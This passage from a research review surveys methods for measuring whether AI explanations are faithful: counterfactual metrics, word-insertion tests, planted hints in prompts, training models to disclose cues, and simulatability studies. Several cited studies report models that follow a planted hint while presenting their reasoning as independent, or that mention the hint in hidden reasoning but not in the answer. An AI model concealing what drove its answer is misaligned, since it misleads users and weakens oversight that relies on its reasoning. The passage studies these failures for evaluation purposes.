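|---|---|---|
| You would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. | 1 | 5 |
| You would have got the loan with an income of £38,000. | 0 | 5 |
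| The loan, an income of £45,000 having been, would have been got. | 1 | 2 |
| The loan, an income of £38,000 having been, would have been got. | 0 | 2 |

Both columns are correct, but the correlation between them is exactly zero. Averaging them would give the second and third explanations fairly similar scores, although one would mislead the applicant and the other is only badly written.

This may partly explain the Bielefeld results. None of the five questions asked how large or difficult the change was, so the study compared proximity with answers about other things. Proximity could still be a poor measure of difficulty. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) points out that users and the model's designer may disagree about how much effort a change requires. Researchers could test this by asking people how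 hard each change would be and comparing their answers with proximity.

Noise in the ratings also weakens correlations. Liedeker and colleagues report low agreement between individual raters and only modest reliability for the averages. If a metric itself contains no random error, the correlation that researchers observe is roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}},$$

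where reliability is the share of the variation in average ratings that reflects real differences between explanations. If it were 0.5, even a metric that matched people's underlying opinions perfectly would reach only 0.71. The trust score's 0.307 would then correspond to a true correlation of 0.43. Noise can't explain the correlations near zero, however, since dividing a number close to zero by 0.71 leaves it close to zero.

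Researchers can look for flaws in a metric without human ratings by testing it on cases where they know what it should show. Dobiczek and colleagues came across such a case when they had GPT-4o edit 25 sentences without any information about the classifier. GPT-4o still scored highest of the four programs on their faithfulness metric, with 0.36 to RELITC's 0.32. This is good reason to doubt the metric, which they suspect depends too much on how often the edits succeed.

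The ratings need similar checks. Schuff and colleagues also asked their crowd workers whether each answer was correct, and these ratings closely followed the automatic scores for answers. This suggests the workers were paying attention, so carelessness is a less likely reason for the weak results on explanations. Another check is to include explanations that contain no information. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) argues that almost any explanation makes users more satisfied than none. In its chess study, some participants read why a recommended move was good ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"), while others read only "This move is the most advantageous". If people rate the empty explanation as highly as the informative one, satisfaction is a poor measure of how informative an explanation is.

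The most direct evidence comes from changing one property of an explanation and keeping the others the same. In the loan example, changing the income should affect the flip rate, and changing the wording should affect the clarity ratings. If each measure changes only when its own property does, both work and they measure different things. If either measure stays the same when its property changes, that measure is faulty.

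In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind with 200 people. They invented the data and the rule a simulated AI used to classify it, so they knew which part of each graph determined the decision. Each explanation highlighted part of a graph, and the researchers set the overlap with the correct part at 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants learned from 20 examples and then predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more.

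Participants predicted less accurately when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct, but they did no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A metric could therefore measure correctness perfectly and still correlate weakly with people's understanding, particularly if most explanations fell in a range where differences in correctness hardly affect users. Baer and colleagues also asked participants to rate the explanations and their own understanding, and these ratings correlated with prediction accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct.

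## Inserting a cue and checking whether the explanation mentions it

Baer and colleagues knew which part of each graph mattered because they had invented the AI. With a real model, researchers can learn a little of this by adding something to the input. If the model's answer changes, the addition must have influenced it, and an explanation of the new answer should mention the addition.

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, turned this idea into an automatic test:

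1. The model labels an input and explains the label.
2. An editing program tries out insertions of a few words at four random positions, with four candidates for each position.
3. The researchers keep the insertions that change the label.
4. A program searches the new explanation for the inserted words. If none of them appear, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

In one example from e-SNLI, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model predicted that the second sentence neither follows from nor contradicts the first, and gave the explanation "Not all men are tall." When the editor inserted "blue" before "suit", the prediction changed to "contradiction" and the explanation became "A man is not a tall person." This explanation failed the test because it did not mention "blue", the word that had changed the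 label.

The researchers tested four systems built on T5-base, a small language model, and trained on explanations written by people. They used e-SNLI and two common-sense tasks: CoS-E, which has multiple-choice questions, and ComVE, where the model picks the more absurd of two sentences. A second program inserted random adjectives and adverbs. The table combines both programs' results and gives the range across the four systems.

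| Dataset | Label changed | Inserted words missing, where the label changed | Inserted words missing, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

The rates are now of historical interest because current models are far more capable. The last column also depends on how thoroughly the researchers searched for failures. More insertions per input would probably have revealed more of them, and a weak editor could make a model look faithful if its insertions never changed the model's label.

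### Rebuilding the input from the reasons

Atanasova and colleagues' second test starts from the explanation rather than the input. If the reasons in an explanation are the model's real ones, an input that contains only those reasons should get the same label.

In ComVE, a system has to pick the absurd sentence from a pair. The researchers replaced the sensible sentence with the system's explanation and had it choose again. Given "Giraffes have long necks" and "Monkeys have long necks", one system correctly picked the second as absurd and explained, "Monkeys have short necks." When it then had to choose between that explanation and "Monkeys have long necks", it picked its own explanation as the absurd one. Between 23% and 40% of explanations failed this way.

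Many e-SNLI explanations follow templates, such as "X is the same as Y", so the researchers made X and Y the new pair of sentences. This worked for only 39% to 45% of cases, because X and Y had to be full sentences. Failures made up 8% to 10% of all cases, or about a fifth of those the researchers could rebuild. They found no workable rules for CoS-E.

Fixed rules can't repair a poor explanation the way GPT-4o could in Fredes and Vitrià's test, so a test that uses them is stricter, but it is limited to tasks with predictable explanations. A failure is also hard to interpret, because a small model may just handle an unusual pair of sentences poorly.

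### What counts as a mention

The automatic check looks for words, but whether an explanation gives the right reason depends on its meaning. The table shows the real explanation from the suit example and two invented ones.

| Explanation of "contradiction" | Contains "blue" | Says that the colour mattered |
|---|---|---|
| A man is not a tall person. | No | No |
| The man's suit is black. | No | Yes |
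| A person in a blue suit is not always tall. | Yes | No |

The check would fail the second explanation, although it gives the right reason, and pass the third, which gives the person's height as the reason. One of the researchers read 800 explanations and found no paraphrases of inserted words, so the check probably rarely failed an explanation for paraphrasing in this study. This is weaker evidence about current models, which are much less tied to stock phrases than a small model trained on templates.

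An explanation may also omit the inserted word because the insertion changed how the model processed the rest of the input. One system correctly classified "Three women are at a bar" as contradicting a sentence about two women having drinks at the bar. When the editor changed the first sentence to "Three women are together at a bar", the system classified it as following from the other sentence. Its explanation, "Two women are three women", is absurd but could accurately describe the error if the extra word caused the system to ignore the numbers. In CoS-E, the editor changed "Where can books be read?" to "Where outside can books be read?" This is a different question, and a good answer need not repeat the word "outside".

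Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an insertion can shift the model's attention to other parts of the input. They assume that this is rare and that the explanation should mention the insertion anyway. The second assumption is reasonable if the aim is to tell users what changed the answer, but it means the test measures completeness as well as accuracy.

### Comparing mentions with the size of the effect

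An explanation that repeats the whole input always passes the first test, because it contains the inserted words. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, identified this flaw and also noted that the test counts an insertion as a cause only if it changes the top label. An insertion that moves a label's probability from 49% to 51% can therefore count, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% may not.

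Their correction measures how far the insertion moves all the probabilities, using the total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y} |P(y) - Q(y)|.$$

Here $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ are the probabilities of label $y$ before and after the insertion. The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word (1 or 0). It is high only if explanations mention influential words and leave out the others.

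Six of the cases that Siegel and colleagues print for Llama 2 70B show how this works:

| Inserted word | TVD | Label changed | Word mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| a *takeout* person | 0.92 | Yes | Yes |
| four *joyous* horses | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
| *gloriously* playing | 0.21 | No | Yes |
| a *corrupt* father | 0.07 | No | No |
| a dog *badly* eats | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| a *prominent* doctor | 0.02 | No | No |

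In the original test, only the first two cases count, and the model gets a perfect score. The correlation across all six is 0.55. It would be 0.81 if the explanation had left out "badly", which made almost no difference to the model's answer. If the explanations had repeated every input in full, all six words would count as mentioned, and the correlation could not be computed because mentions would not vary.

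The correction changed which explanations looked best. On ECQA, a common-sense question set, the Llama 2 models failed the original test least often, with 24% to 32% of explanations unfaithful, but the correlations were only 0.04 to 0.08. The explanations were long and mentioned nearly everything. On e-SNLI, the models failed more often (29% to 46%), but the correlations were higher, between 0.14 and 0.41.

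The new score still relies on matching words. Siegel and colleagues did not check for synonyms and point out that an illogical explanation would score well if it contained the right words.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on 75 models, found that larger and more capable models did consistently better. It also gives an example of a cause that would be hard to guess. Qwen2.5-72B assigned a 99.8% probability to the answer that a text about an older man sweeping the ground near a building did not settle whether he was outdoors. When the text described the building as "greyish", the model assigned a 93.8% probability to his being outdoors. It explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, which most readers would accept.

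The follow-up also reports that correlations have a weakness, because they depend on the share of insertions that change the model's answer. Suppose a model mentions 80% of the words that change its answer and 20% of those that don't. If half of all insertions change the answer, the correlation between changes and mentions is 0.60. If only one in 20 does, the correlation falls to 0.31, although the mention rates are the same. The follow-up therefore recommends a score based on the two mention rates, which does not depend on how often insertions change the answer.

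Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) raise a more basic objection in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. They argue that such tests show only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, because the tests ignore its inner workings. Siegel and colleagues reply that if an insertion changes the output, researchers have learned something true about how the model decides. That seems right, but they have learned only that the output depends on this word in this input, not how the word affects it.

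### Planting an answer in the prompt

Inserting random adjectives rarely changes a current model's answer, so researchers now mostly insert more persuasive cues. Turpin and colleagues introduced this version of the test in 2023. Researchers usually check whether the cue is mentioned in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Typical cues are "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", a fake answer key in the question's metadata, or a piece of grading code that reveals the supposedly correct option.

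*CRoS* (2026) describes a careful current version. The researchers choose questions that the model answers correctly on its own, then add a hint that suggests a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, its own ignorance is an unlikely reason. An LLM judge then reads the reasoning, and the score is

$$\frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}.$$

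Early scores were low. In January 2025, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, by Chua and Evans, marked the suggested answers with a black square. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations acknowledged the square in 3% of the cases where the model had followed it, compared with 17% to 35% for three reasoning models.

An LLM judge can recognize a paraphrase, but researchers still have to decide what it should accept as an acknowledgement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much this decision affects the results. It covers 10,276 cases in which 12 open models had switched to a hinted answer, and scores the same reasoning in three ways. A keyword search counted 74.4% of the cases as faithful. Adding a panel of language models for the cases without a keyword raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which was asked whether the hint served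 as a reason for the answer, counted 69.7% as faithful.

The gap was widest for hints from a professor, where the panel method gave 97.3% and Claude 53.9%. Their kappa was 0.06, hardly better than chance. In a typical disputed case, the model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and writes that it "also" arrives at B. The keyword search accepts this explanation because it mentions the professor, while Claude rejects it because the model presents its answer as the result of its own analysis.

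Young considers both readings defensible, but the stricter one is better for judging faithfulness. In every case in the data, the model gave a different answer without the hint, so a claim to have reached B independently is at least misleading. The looser reading is still common. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the judge's instructions for the professor hint are to look for "any reference to a professor, academic authority, or Stanford affiliation".

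The choice also affects comparisons between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the panel and seventh with Claude. No people labelled the cases, so the study can't show how accurate either method was.

The result also depends on whether the judge reads the model's reasoning or only its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning of 12 open models with the answers they showed to users. In 55.4% of the cases where a hint had swayed the model, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer.

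### Training models to admit a cue

If researchers can score acknowledgements automatically, they can also train models to make them. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model when a simulator can use the model's reasoning to predict its answer to a second version of the question. When the first version contains a planted cue, the second omits it, so the simulator has to infer whether the cue affected the answer. When the reasoning misleads the simulator, the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence, and training favours the rewrite over the original.

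In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last doughnut and adds that they think it wasn't. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b noted this opinion in its reasoning but justified answering "no" by calling the act minor, without mentioning that the opinion had affected its answer. After training, it still followed the user's opinion but disclosed this. It first argued that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered "no" again.

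The headline gain was 35 points with planted cues and 2 points on general questions, where the second version was a related question written by a language model. The two figures use different scales. The second is plain accuracy, but the first is a combined score:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{share of influenced cases detected} \times \text{share of uninfluenced cases cleared}}.$$

This score is very low if the simulator misses most of the influenced cases, however well it does on the rest. On SNLI, training raised the share of influenced cases detected from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. Hase and Potts mention that even before training, the simulator typically predicted correctly for about 80% of the reasoning with planted cues, mainly because most cues had not changed the answer. Plain accuracy could therefore have risen by no more than about 20 points.

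That is still ten times the gain on general questions, and the main reason is probably how much the reasoning has to convey. With a planted cue, one sentence admitting its influence is enough, and nearly all rewrites succeeded. A related question might ask for the least likely option instead of the most likely one, or about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. To make the answer predictable, the reasoning has to contain a principle that carries over, and 20% to 30% of rewrites still failed after ten attempts. There was no gain at all on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On two of the other four datasets, the simulator improved because the model's answers had become more predictable, not because its reasoning had become more informative. (How much explanations add to a simulator's predictions is a question in its own right.)

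The training carried over to new planted cues, but not between planted cues and general questions. It also helped little with cues against an answer, such as a fake comment marking an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the combined score on these cues rose only from 53% to 57%, while it rose from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an answer. The model had apparently learned to report a particular kind of influence rather than influences in general. Hase and Potts call their cues "somewhat artificial" and consider them better suited to developing methods than to measuring how well monitoring would work in practice.

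### Removing objects from photographs

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (September 2026) applied the insertion tests to models that answer questions about pictures, but it removes evidence instead of planting an answer. An image editor deletes one object from a photograph, such as a stroller that a woman is pushing, and the researchers compare the model's answers before and after. They count the object as mentioned if it appears in the explanation for either picture, because a model cannot reasonably be expected to mention an object that has been removed.

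Eight open models answered questions about 5,307 pairs of pictures, and all scored between 0.86 and 0.96 on the pass-or-fail measure. High scores are easy to get on this measure because an explanation fails only if the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the removed object, and answers seldom changed. In a sample of 500 pairs, Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer in 9.4% of cases when it answered before explaining. A model that changed its answer at this rate and never mentioned a removed object would still score about 0.91.

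The correlation score was more informative. Explanations written after the answer averaged 0.30 and 0.26 on the two datasets, compared with 0.20 and 0.13 for reasoning written before it. All 16 comparisons favoured explaining afterwards. This may not hold for other tasks, since with Llama 2 explaining afterwards scored higher on e-SNLI but lower on ComVE. Even at the higher scores, whether an explanation mentions an object is only a weak guide to how much the object mattered.

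Picture editing introduces errors. A manual check of 141 examples found that 87.9% of the edits and their descriptions were correct, and that the language model that looked for mentions was right in 92.2%. To test whether traces of editing affected the answers, the researchers also had the editor reproduce pictures without removing anything. This changed Qwen3.5-9B's probabilities by 0.035 on average, compared with 0.096 when the editor removed an object, so editing alone may account for part of the measured effect but not most of it.

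### Ground truth for one cause

A planted cue gives researchers ground truth about only one cause, the one they chose. An explanation can therefore get full marks if it reports that the model followed the cue but invents everything else, and none if it omits the cue but accurately describes the rest of the model's reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that omits the cue may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that affected an answer.

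To test this, they had models explain the same switched answer many times. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one explanation mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for a small Gemma model, but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. Extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention for fake metadata and black squares. This suggests that some omissions are due to chance or brevity, but a user normally reads one explanation, and the missing cue is the one that changed the answer. Their judge was also unreliable. It agreed with the researchers' own labels in 80% of cases but found only 31% of the real acknowledgements. Agreement could still be that high because acknowledgements were rare.

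The reply to the wider objection is that knowing one cause for certain makes the test cheap and its failures clear. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses planted hints because the source of any unfaithfulness is then "planted and known". Researchers need only run the model with and without the cue and have a judge read the result. Young's strictest judge cost $48.99 for all 10,276 cases, or about half a cent each, while CounterEval's ratings would have cost roughly $72 per explanation. If a model switches to the professor's answer and claims to have worked it out independently, the explanation is misleading whatever else influenced the model.

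Passing this test is much harder to interpret than failing it, because an explanation that mentions an inserted cue may still omit causes that nobody inserted, and finding those takes experiments on the model's ordinary behaviour. In the restaurant example, researchers could add "A food critic considers this review positive" and quickly check whether a language model's explanation mentions the critic's influence. They would still not know whether the food or the conjunction had decided the label of the original review.

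## Asking people to predict the model from its explanation

Most explanations imply something about inputs other than the one they explain, and researchers can test this without planting a cue. A reader uses the explanation to predict the model's answers to related questions, and the researchers then put those questions to the model. Yanda Chen and colleagues developed this test for free-text explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, which first appeared in 2023. (The results below come from the version presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2024.)

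In the paper's opening example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because a BLT contains bacon and people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, seldom eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. The explanation is coherent, yet it gives readers the wrong idea of how GPT-4 answers such questions.

### Precision and generality

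Chen and colleagues use two scores. Let $e_x$ be the explanation of the model's answer to question $x$, and let $x'$ be a related question. The reader's prediction is $h_{e_x}(x')$ and the model's actual answer is $o_{x'}$. Some related questions drop out because the explanation gives no basis for a prediction, and $C^*$ is the set of those that remain. Simulation precision is the share of correct predictions:

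$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbb{1}[h_{e_x}(x') = o_{x'}].$$

Simulation generality is higher when the remaining questions differ more from each other:

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{x' \neq x''} \alpha(x', x''),$$

where $\alpha$ is the similarity of two questions. One of the three versions of $\alpha$ divides the number of content words that two questions share by the number of different content words in both.

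Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. The example and the penguin question come from the paper, while the model's answers in the table are invented.

| Related question | Prediction from the explanation | Model's answer (invented) | Correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can penguins fly? | Yes | No | No |
| Can sparrows fly? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
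| Can owls fly? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would a robin need a bridge to cross a river? | No | No | Yes |
| Can bats fly? | None | Yes | Not counted |

Precision is 3/4. The model is right about penguins, but its answer lowers the explanation's precision because it contradicts "all birds can fly". If the model had wrongly answered that penguins can fly, precision would have been 1.

For generality, the first three questions share the word "fly", so any two of them have one content word in common out of three, a similarity of 1/3. None of them shares a content word with the robin question, so the average similarity over all six pairs is 1/6 and generality is 0.83. Without the robin question, generality would be 0.67.

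Precision depends heavily on which questions are asked. Replacing sparrows and owls with ostriches and kiwis could lower it to 0.25 even if the model and the explanation stayed the same. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write the questions because paying people to write them would have been expensive. The first version of *Do Models Explain Themselves?* acknowledges that language models probably miss some relevant questions, and recommends that users and developers decide which kinds they care about.

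### What an explanation entails

Predictions also depend on what readers add from their own knowledge. To limit this, Chen and colleagues turned prediction into a question of logic. Annotators had to judge whether the original question, answer and explanation together entailed an answer to the new question. If so, they followed two rules:

1. Stick to the model's claims, even if they are wrong.
2. Where the explanation lacks a fact, assume that the model knows it, and look it up if necessary.

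For example, a model explains that Olympus Mons would stick out of the Mariana Trench because the mountain is about 22 kilometres tall and the trench about 11 kilometres deep. An annotator then predicts whether the model would say the mountain would also stick out of the Japan Trench. The explanation gives the mountain's height but not the depth of this trench, so the annotator looks it up, finds about 8 kilometres and predicts "yes".

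The second rule can make a good explanation look bad. If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, an annotator will predict that it will answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can. A model that mistakenly classed pigs as non-omnivores would answer "no", which is consistent with its explanation but counts as a failure. Chen and colleagues accept this because checking the model's beliefs for every question would take too long.

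The annotators worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They had to get at least 9 of 11 questions right in a qualifying exam, and the researchers answered their queries on Slack. Three people judged each related question, and each was paid $0.60 per judgement, or about $18 an hour. With ten questions per explanation, the judgements cost about $18 per explanation.

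People often disagreed about what an explanation entailed. One model explained that a monkey would not outlive a human being because monkeys live for 20 years on average and humans for 80. Some annotators thought this showed how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because the explanation compares average lifespans. Others thought it did not, because the explanation doesn't mention turtles or sharks.

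The rules don't settle this. The Olympus Mons explanation gave one of the two numbers needed, but the monkey explanation gives only a method. An annotator who accepts the method will look up both lifespans and predict the correct answer. The annotator is then largely assuming that the model has its facts right, and the prediction would succeed for any model that does, regardless of the explanation.

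Agreement was moderate on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require combining several facts, with a kappa of 0.504. It was only 0.265 on Stanford Human Preference, where the model picks the more helpful of two replies to an online post. If the share of unpredictable questions was as reported and the other answers were evenly split, two people gave the same judgement about 67% of the time on StrategyQA and 53% on Stanford Human Preference, compared with about 35% expected by chance.

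### Precise explanations and plausible ones

Chen and colleagues first checked that precision could detect explanations they knew to be bad. They took StrategyQA questions that the model had answered correctly and made it justify the opposite answer. Precision was 38.2% for these forced explanations and 83.4% for normal ones. The test was fairly easy, since an argument for the wrong answer often implies wrong answers to related questions. It doesn't show that precision would detect an explanation that gives the wrong reason for the model's actual answer.

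On StrategyQA, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Precision was similar whether the model reasoned before answering or explained its answer afterwards. People who explained their own answers and then answered related questions had a precision of 91.5%, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4 on the same examples. Memory may explain part of this gap, because people who have just written down a principle may try to stick to it.

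In the best-known result, precision was almost unrelated to plausibility. Annotators rated how well each explanation justified the correct answer, and the correlation between these ratings and precision was 0.012 or 0.021, depending on the correlation measure. The two can differ, as with the odd advice about insulin in CounterEval.

However, the near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers compared four explanations of each question, and on StrategyQA only about six of the ten related questions per explanation allowed a prediction. If the true precision is 80%, a score from six questions has a standard error of 16 percentage points, while the average scores of the four kinds of explanation differed by only seven points. Much of the variation in precision must therefore have been luck, which pulls any correlation towards zero. Chen and colleagues point out that plausibility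 ratings from different people correlated at 0.388, so noise in those ratings can't explain the result. The first version of *Do Models Explain Themselves?* also ruled out noise in precision, but the ICML version no longer makes that claim. The result still shows that plausibility ratings were of little use for choosing between explanations of similar quality.

### Is agreeing with people enough?

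Because human predictions are expensive, Chen and colleagues tested whether language models could make them instead.

| Pair of readers | Kappa, StrategyQA | Kappa, preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.504 | 0.265 |
| A person and GPT-4 | 0.486 | 0.296 |
| A person and GPT-3 | 0.339 | 0.058 |

They concluded that GPT-4 "can approximate human simulators" and used it for the preference task, but kept human readers for StrategyQA. GPT-4 replaced people on the task where they agreed with each other least, which made their level of agreement easiest to match.

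A simplified calculation shows how low this bar is. Suppose that every question has one correct prediction, that "yes" and "no" are equally common, and that readers make mistakes independently. If two readers are right with probabilities $p$ and $q$, then

$$\kappa = (2p-1)(2q-1).$$

On the preference task, a kappa of 0.265 between two people means that each is right about 76% of the time, and GPT-4's kappa of 0.296 with people means that it is right about 79% of the time. A reader who was always right would reach a kappa of 0.51 with each person, so a reader who only matches the agreement between people is far from perfect. The majority vote of three people would be right about 85% of the time, so replacing all three with GPT-4 would make the predictions less accurate. On StrategyQA, the same calculation gives 85% for people and 84% for GPT-4.

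*Beyond correlation* (2024) uses an extreme case to make a similar point, that noisy human labels can make a machine look like a good substitute for people. If two people give different labels, a third label chosen at random can't agree with them less than they agree with each other. GPT-4 was not guessing at random, though, and across 1,532 related questions it tended to agree with people more where they agreed with each other (r = 0.398).

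A more serious problem is that readers may share the same mistakes. In the preference task, a person and GPT-4 could both ignore the explanation and choose the reply they like better. They would often agree with each other, and often predict the model correctly, because it was also choosing the better reply. Other studies have looked directly for such shortcuts in model readers. When GPT-4 was both the reader and the model explaining itself, it could rely on its own taste. This makes one of the paper's comparisons hard to interpret. Precision averaged 89.0% on preferences and 79.8% on StrategyQA. Chen and colleagues tentatively attribute the gap to the complexity of the model's decisions, but the readers also differed, with people on one task and GPT-4 on the other.

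A model reader can also be consistent without being reliable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), LLM judges gave the same verdict in 86% of repeated trials, but different judges agreed only 76% of the time. A researcher who used only one judge would see stable results and might not notice that another judge would have given different ones.

GPT-4 was therefore about as good as a single annotator, if its mistakes were independent of people's. That may be good enough to rank explanation methods over thousands of questions, provided the mistakes affect all methods equally, but it isn't good enough to decide whether a particular explanation misleads people.

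### Predictions with and without the explanation

A precision of 80% doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, because readers might have predicted many answers without it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) therefore had readers make predictions first without explanations and then with them. The 28 volunteers were students, and most used language models frequently. They saw a StrategyQA question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and had to predict "yes" or "no" even if they were unsure. Later they saw the same material again with GPT-4's explanation.

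Language models freely wrote three of the seven kinds of follow-up question, and the other four changed the original question in a specific way.

| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Facts added | 76% | 82% |
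| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Quantifier changed, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

With explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose by only two percentage points, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. If 60 or more predictions changed between the two rounds, a net gain of 15 could be due to chance. Everyone also saw the version without explanations first, so a second look at the questions may have contributed to both increases. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but their results are better evidence that explanations make people more confident.

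Participants did worse than chance when the follow-up question reversed an assumption. In one case, GPT-4 had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the follow-up was whether they could if someone modified them to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. GPT-4's explanation included differences in shape and weight, which suggests that the answer would now be "yes", but also a difference in purpose, which suggests that it would still be "no". As with the turtles and sharks, careful readers could disagree about what the explanation implies.

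The participants' notes show that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question. Sometimes explanations misled participants, as when one took a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs as a sign that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

Explanations raised accuracy much more when the readers were language models, by about 31 points on average for GPT-3.5 and about 15 for GPT-4.1. But unlike the volunteers, the models could decline to make a prediction, which counted as wrong, so they could also gain accuracy by answering more questions. In one typical condition, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, while the share of questions it answered rose from 57% to 91%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84% to 88%. Answering more questions, with no change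 in that accuracy, would have produced 29 of the 33 points gained.

Learning that a prediction is possible is a benefit, and some of the extra questions may have been harder. Still, the human experiment measured something closer to the rise from 84% to 88% than to the 33-point gain. The models were also poor stand-ins for the volunteers, matching their predictions only about 60% of the time. If both had said "yes" about half the time, this agreement would give a kappa of 0.2.

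### Explanations that supply missing facts

In June 2026, the same researchers compared different kinds of explanation in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), this time without human readers. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Some explanations came from the models and others from an attribution method, which alters parts of the passage to find which ones affect the answer. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

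| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential sentence and word, reworded by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The large advantage for reasoning written before the answer is surprising, because both earlier studies had found little difference between the two kinds of self-explanation. The likely reason is that an explanation could reveal what the passage said. The published prompts contain the two questions, the model's first answer and the explanation, but not the passage. In one case, GPT-5-mini first predicted that a model would give 1890 as the founding date of the Office of Eastern Medicine. After seeing the model's reasoning,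 which mentioned that the passage discussed only an Office of Western Medicine, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would call the question unanswerable.

Hong and Roth tested this by giving GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and having it predict another model's answers. On average, a model's own reasoning added 21.5 points and another model's reasoning added 19.6, so about nine-tenths of the benefit didn't depend on which model wrote the reasoning. Hong and Roth also conclude that most of the benefit came from information about the task. The test would be more informative if the reader had the passage from the start, because explanations could then help only by revealing something about the model.

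The choice of reader mattered too. When DeepSeek-R1 made the predictions for Llama, reasoning still helped most, adding 17.9 points, but the quoted sentence added only 3.9 instead of 16.9. For the reworded explanations, the two readers made exactly the same prediction in 14% of cases.

### Predicting a summary or medical advice

All these studies use questions with short answers. Even the best explanation wouldn't let anyone predict the exact wording of a summary. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore split each explanation into small points and checked whether those points appeared in the model's later outputs.

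Suppose a model explains that a news summary should include the main event, its date and a quotation. A new article counts as a test only if it contains all three. If the model's summary of that article includes the event and date but not the quotation, precision is 2/3. For medical advice, the researchers split the explanation into details about the patient, which must appear in the new question, and suggestions, which should appear in the new answer.

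GPT-4 Turbo wrote the outputs, explanations and new inputs, and also split the explanations into points. Three students per task checked the results.

| | News summaries | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations split correctly | 96% | 57% |
| New inputs that contained every point | 74 of 76 | 52 of 90 |
| Precision, reasoning before the answer | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Precision, explanation after the answer | 0.89 | 0.59 |
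| Average kappa, two people | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Average kappa, a person and GPT-4 Turbo | 0.61 | 0.65 |

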